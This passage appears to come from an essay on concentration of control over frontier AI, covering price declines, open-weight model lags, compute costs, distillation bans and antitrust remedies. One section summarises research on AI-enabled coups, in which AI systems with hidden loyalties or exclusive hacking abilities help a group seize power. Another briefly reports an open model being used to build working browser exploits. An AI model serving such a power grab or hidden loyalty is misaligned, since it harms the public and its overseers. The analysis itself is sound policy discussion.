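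Unequal treatment would count in favour of shared control, but the June cases are hard to compare. The government issued an order to Anthropic but only a request to OpenAI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) observes that the government never explained why it had singled out Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a connection with the Pentagon dispute. But Anthropic had already released Fable to the public, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched its model, so a request may have been enough to restrict it. Officials also had a report of a specific weakness in Fable, though Anthropic considered the weakness trivial.

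Comparing several models with similar test results would give better evidence. Suppose the NSA judged four models equally dangerous, two from companies that had donated to the president's allies and two from companies that had criticised him. If officials cleared the first pair in 10 days and the second in 50, that would point to favouritism, unless the critics' safeguards were worse. If all four took about 30 days, the rival-power account would be more plausible. The comparison could also include a small developer with no lobbyists. A list of trusted partners and the dates they joined would allow a similar check on customers.

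Evidence of what companies ask for after officials have cleared their own models would also help. A developer that wanted a share of control would try to keep the restrictions on its rivals, while one that merely tolerated state control would try to end them for everyone. OpenAI's public objection in June is slight evidence of the latter, but records of private lobbying would be more informative. Most of those records are secret. Committees of the new Congress could demand some of them from January 2027, and Legion LegalTech's lawsuit might reveal others.

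On either account, the government has made chips and models harder for some people to get, so the third condition is met. The accounts differ on the second and fourth, since a company that can't predict or influence these decisions isn't shaping the law or gaining more say over it. But even if officials favoured no company and rewarded whoever obeyed, the resource could still end up in few hands. Those officials would not necessarily be oligarchs in Aristotle's sense, but a hospital that lost access to a model for criticising them would be harmed just as much.

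## Open-weight models and falling prices

The June order took Fable 5 away from its users within hours, but it did not stop other developers from building a model as good. Land is different, because nobody in Sparta could have made more of it. If rivals can soon reproduce whatever a frontier model does, the model is more like Thales's olive presses, which earned him a lot of money for one harvest.

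### The price of a fixed level of ability

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's attempt to measure how fast prices are falling. Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, at different dates over three years. The price of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

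Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year to have a model summarise letters. If prices kept falling at that rate, work of the same quality would cost about $7,700 the next year and $600 the year after.

The price of a given score falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter when the score is newly reached and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, most of the profit from a lead comes in the first few months.

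Other estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. It cites earlier work that found 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another, and an older Epoch AI estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold. Prices may also understate costs. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the drop.

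A falling price also doesn't mean that control is spreading. OpenAI made both of the models in the science example, so the customer who saved so much money still depended on OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leaders less than they appear to, because the leaders keep making their own models cheaper. Customers gain from the lower prices, but if a developer refuses to serve them, they can't do much unless someone else sells a similar model.

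### How far the open models trail

Open-weight models offer that alternative, because any company with enough chips can run them. The strongest in late 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, whose *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s, which would cost about $1 million at $30,000 a chip. A hospital group or a small cloud company could afford that, but a household couldn't. Smaller open models can run on a home computer, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best of them matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier.

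*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a public closed model had reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, came out on 1 December and was 177 days behind. Several flagship open releases since 2024 had trailed by roughly two to six months at launch.

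Estimates of the lag in particular skills are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's own. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the British government's AI institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| What the test measures | Open models | Lag | Source |
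|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, December 2026 | Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, August 2026 | Best available | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Assembling furniture from photos, September 2026 | Best available | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Eight private tests | Best available | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
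| Nine public tests | Best available | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

A developer can inflate its model's score on a public test by training on the test questions or similar ones. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, revised its main index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro widened from 3 points to 12. Kimi beat every other model on one test of work at a computer terminal, but on a test of scientific research it scored 34%, compared with 63% for the leader.

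Amazon (2026) found the same pattern when it tested Ergo. On a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro got 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, both ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. On private tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Opus 5.5 got 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October, got 39.4%, slightly below Anthropic's previous Opus model. Amazon chose those tasks and wants people to use Ergo, so Ergo's lead over Kimi may be exaggerated. But Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails Opus, except perhaps that it owns part of Anthropic.

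Ergo also complicates the idea that open weights take power from large companies. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, and it profits when customers rent those chips to run a free model. Open weights weaken a developer's control over access to models, but they may increase demand for the chips owned by hyperscalers such as Amazon.

### What money still buys

Matching an old score is getting cheaper, while setting a new one is getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, its 2023 budget would last about four days. The best models are also expensive to use. Artificial Analysis paid $10.04 per task to run Opus 5.5 at its highest setting and $1.27 for an OpenAI model that scored three points lower.

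Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market could end up with very few firms, because training a model is a large fixed cost and each extra answer costs little. If two developers each spend $5 billion on a model, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 10 million, the first needs $50 from each customer to recover the money and the second needs $500. The larger firm can charge less, attract more customers and spend more on its next model. They described competition among the leading developers at the time as fierce, so their argument is about where the market could go. They also worried about firms that own several stages of the supply chain, as Google does.

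A rival with money may still be unable to buy enough chips, because demand exceeds supply, and it also needs electricity to run them. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 watts including servers and cooling, so a million of them need about 1.4 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor. New power plants and grid connections can take years. China builds power plants quickly but is short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

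Followers don't need to match this spending to stay close, because somebody else has already paid for the experiments that failed. In data Epoch AI published in May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly below the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached about six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot's total was also below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

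The evidence on prices and lags shows that a developer can't sell the same model at a high price for long, but it doesn't show that a newcomer could take the lead. Nobody has yet taken the lead without an enormous supply of chips.

### A fixed lag when progress speeds up

Leading developers may also widen their lead because they use their best models for research before anyone else has equally good ones. Whether this makes the lead grow depends on how one measures the lead.

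Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader, and each developer's rate of progress depends only on how capable its own models already are (d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) for both, where *x* is capability). The rival then reaches every level of capability exactly four months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But the gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress, so it grows whenever progress accelerates.

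Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A four-month lag is worth 2 points at the slower speed and nearly 5 at the faster one. At 56 points a year it would be worth almost 19, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. (The real gap in early 2026 averaged 8 points, more than this simple calculation predicts, so the frontier doesn't advance as smoothly as the example assumes.)

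If progress became ten times as fast, four months would bring as much progress as forty months used to, and forty months is the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the models of July 2026. A company that was ahead by that much, even briefly, would have a very different kind of lead from the one Raschka measures.

The lag itself would grow if the leader also had an advantage the rival couldn't copy, such as revenue that bought more chips each year. It would shrink if researchers changed jobs, published their methods, or trained new models on the leader's answers. So far, broad indexes show no clear trend. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four in the first half of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Either AI hasn't yet accelerated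 the leaders' research enough to widen their lead, or the followers are accelerating too.

These comparisons leave out models that developers haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, an open model that appears to be three months behind is really five months behind. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, so an index of public models wouldn't count it.

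In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the worst use of such a lead, which is to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and co-authors argue that sufficiently capable AI could replace them. They identify three sources of danger: AI systems that obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to abilities that would help in a coup, such as hacking or designing weapons. An AI system that reliably obeyed its owner would be safer for an oligarch than the mercenaries in Aristotle's *Politics*, whose general could take power himself.

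The argument depends on those abilities arriving while one group is still ahead. At the pace of 2025, a lead of a few months was probably too short to turn a better coding model into control of a state. If research ran ten times as fast, the same lead might be long enough. Davidson and co-authors recommend giving several parties access to the strongest systems so that they can check one another. Open weights help with this only after the lag has passed, which may be too late in the case these researchers fear most.

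### Law that could prolong a lead

A government could lengthen the lag by restricting the publication of weights. None of the frontier laws in California, New York or the EU does this directly. The EU's comes closest, because it requires developers of open models with systemic risk to reduce serious risks, which is difficult once the weights are public. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on imports of Chinese AI technology, worded so broadly that it might have made downloading a Chinese model a crime.

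Judging roughly from the lag data, such a ban would nearly double the lag between the frontier and the open models that American companies can use. On 3 December, an American company that could use Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, while one limited to American open models was 177 days behind. The main beneficiaries of the ban would be the American developers that sell closed models.

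Open-weight models can help attackers. Epoch AI used one, GLM-5.3, to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could have refused the request or suspended the account, whereas users can remove an open model's safeguards. But defenders can use the same model, and banning it after its release wouldn't remove the copies criminals already have.

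Liability law could have a similar effect without mentioning open weights. American courts can already hold a developer responsible for harm caused by its negligence. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and make developers liable for defects. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer project should qualify for this exemption, but a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers might not.

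None of these rules makes a developer liable for everything anyone later does with its model. A rule that did would burden open-weight developers most, because they can't see who is using the model or cut anyone off. Open-source developers feared that SB 1047 would do this. A fairer rule would base liability on whether the developer tested for foreseeable misuse and took reasonable precautions before publishing, which a careful small company could do.

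### Contracts against copying

Developers have already written the most direct restrictions on rivals into their own terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. That includes distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Meta released Llama 2's weights publicly, but its licence barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta relaxed this restriction for Llama 3.1.

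Contracts don't stop everyone. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, copying partly explains Kimi's short lag, though it is hard to say how much. Copyright offers developers such as Anthropic little help, because the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that material a machine generates without sufficient human control has no copyright protection.

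Contract terms therefore restrain honest domestic entrants more than foreign companies that use false names. An American start-up with investors and a public address can't risk a lawsuit from its main supplier. A statute against distillation could also bind people who never agreed to any contract. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a milder provision that applied safety duties to some models trained on a frontier model's output, but the legislature replaced that text.

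Contract terms against building competing models will matter more as AI does more research. In 2023 they mainly stopped rivals from copying a model's answers. By 2026 AI was writing most of the leading developers' code, so barring a rival from using a model to build its own could deny that rival the best research tool. The leading developer could use its model to improve the next one while forbidding every customer to do the same. Courts could enforce this restriction as a contract, without a new law. A ban on copying answers protects an investment and seems easier to defend than a ban on using the model to write ordinary software for a competing product.

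### Keeping entry open

Antitrust law could limit such terms if they came from a company with enough market power, but enforcers have so far done little about frontier developers. The US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, it warned that these partnerships could restrict rivals' access to computing and engineers and make it harder for the developers to switch suppliers, but it required nothing of the companies. Britain's competition authority looked at all three partnerships and decided it couldn't investigate them further under merger law.

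The case against Google over internet search led to firmer action. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini AI app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped that request after Anthropic argued that it would be harmed by a forced sale. This is awkward for antitrust enforcers who want more competitors at the frontier, because some of the money that makes Anthropic a strong competitor to Google comes from Google.

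Another approach would require developers to serve customers on equal terms, as railways and telephone companies have had to. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose this for parts of the AI industry in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American law generally lets a company choose its customers, so Congress or a state would have to create the duty. Europe has gone somewhat further. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority, which was investigating Meta, ordered it to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp during the investigation. That order concerned access to a messaging service, but a developer that refused to sell its model to competitors could face a similar argument.

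The United States imposed such a duty in 1956, when it settled an antitrust suit against the Bell telephone company by making it license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000, without royalties. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the telephone network and could keep competitors out, so free access to its patents didn't help them there. Similarly, cheap access to frontier models might lead to many new medical or legal products and still leave anyone without chips unable to build frontier models.

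An equal-access duty would also need an exception for safety. Requiring a developer to sell a model with dangerous hacking abilities to everyone would defeat the purpose of programmes like Project Glasswing. The law could let the developer refuse customers on published grounds, applied equally to its business partners and competitors. When computing capacity is short, the developer would have to ration it by a rule that doesn't favour customers with close ties to it.

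Public compute addresses the chip shortage directly, but on a small scale. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 300 times as many. The EU has proposed "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, which would still be a small fraction of OpenAI's supply. California has asked only for a plan for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster.

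In September 2025, Swiss universities published the weights, data and methods of Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained on a national supercomputer of this scale. Researchers can inspect Apertus far more thoroughly than any leading model, but it was well behind the frontier when it appeared. Public machines are better suited to running open models than to competing with OpenAI on training. At 35 chips a copy, Isambard-AI could hold about 150 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, enough to serve many hospitals and universities that a private developer had refused.
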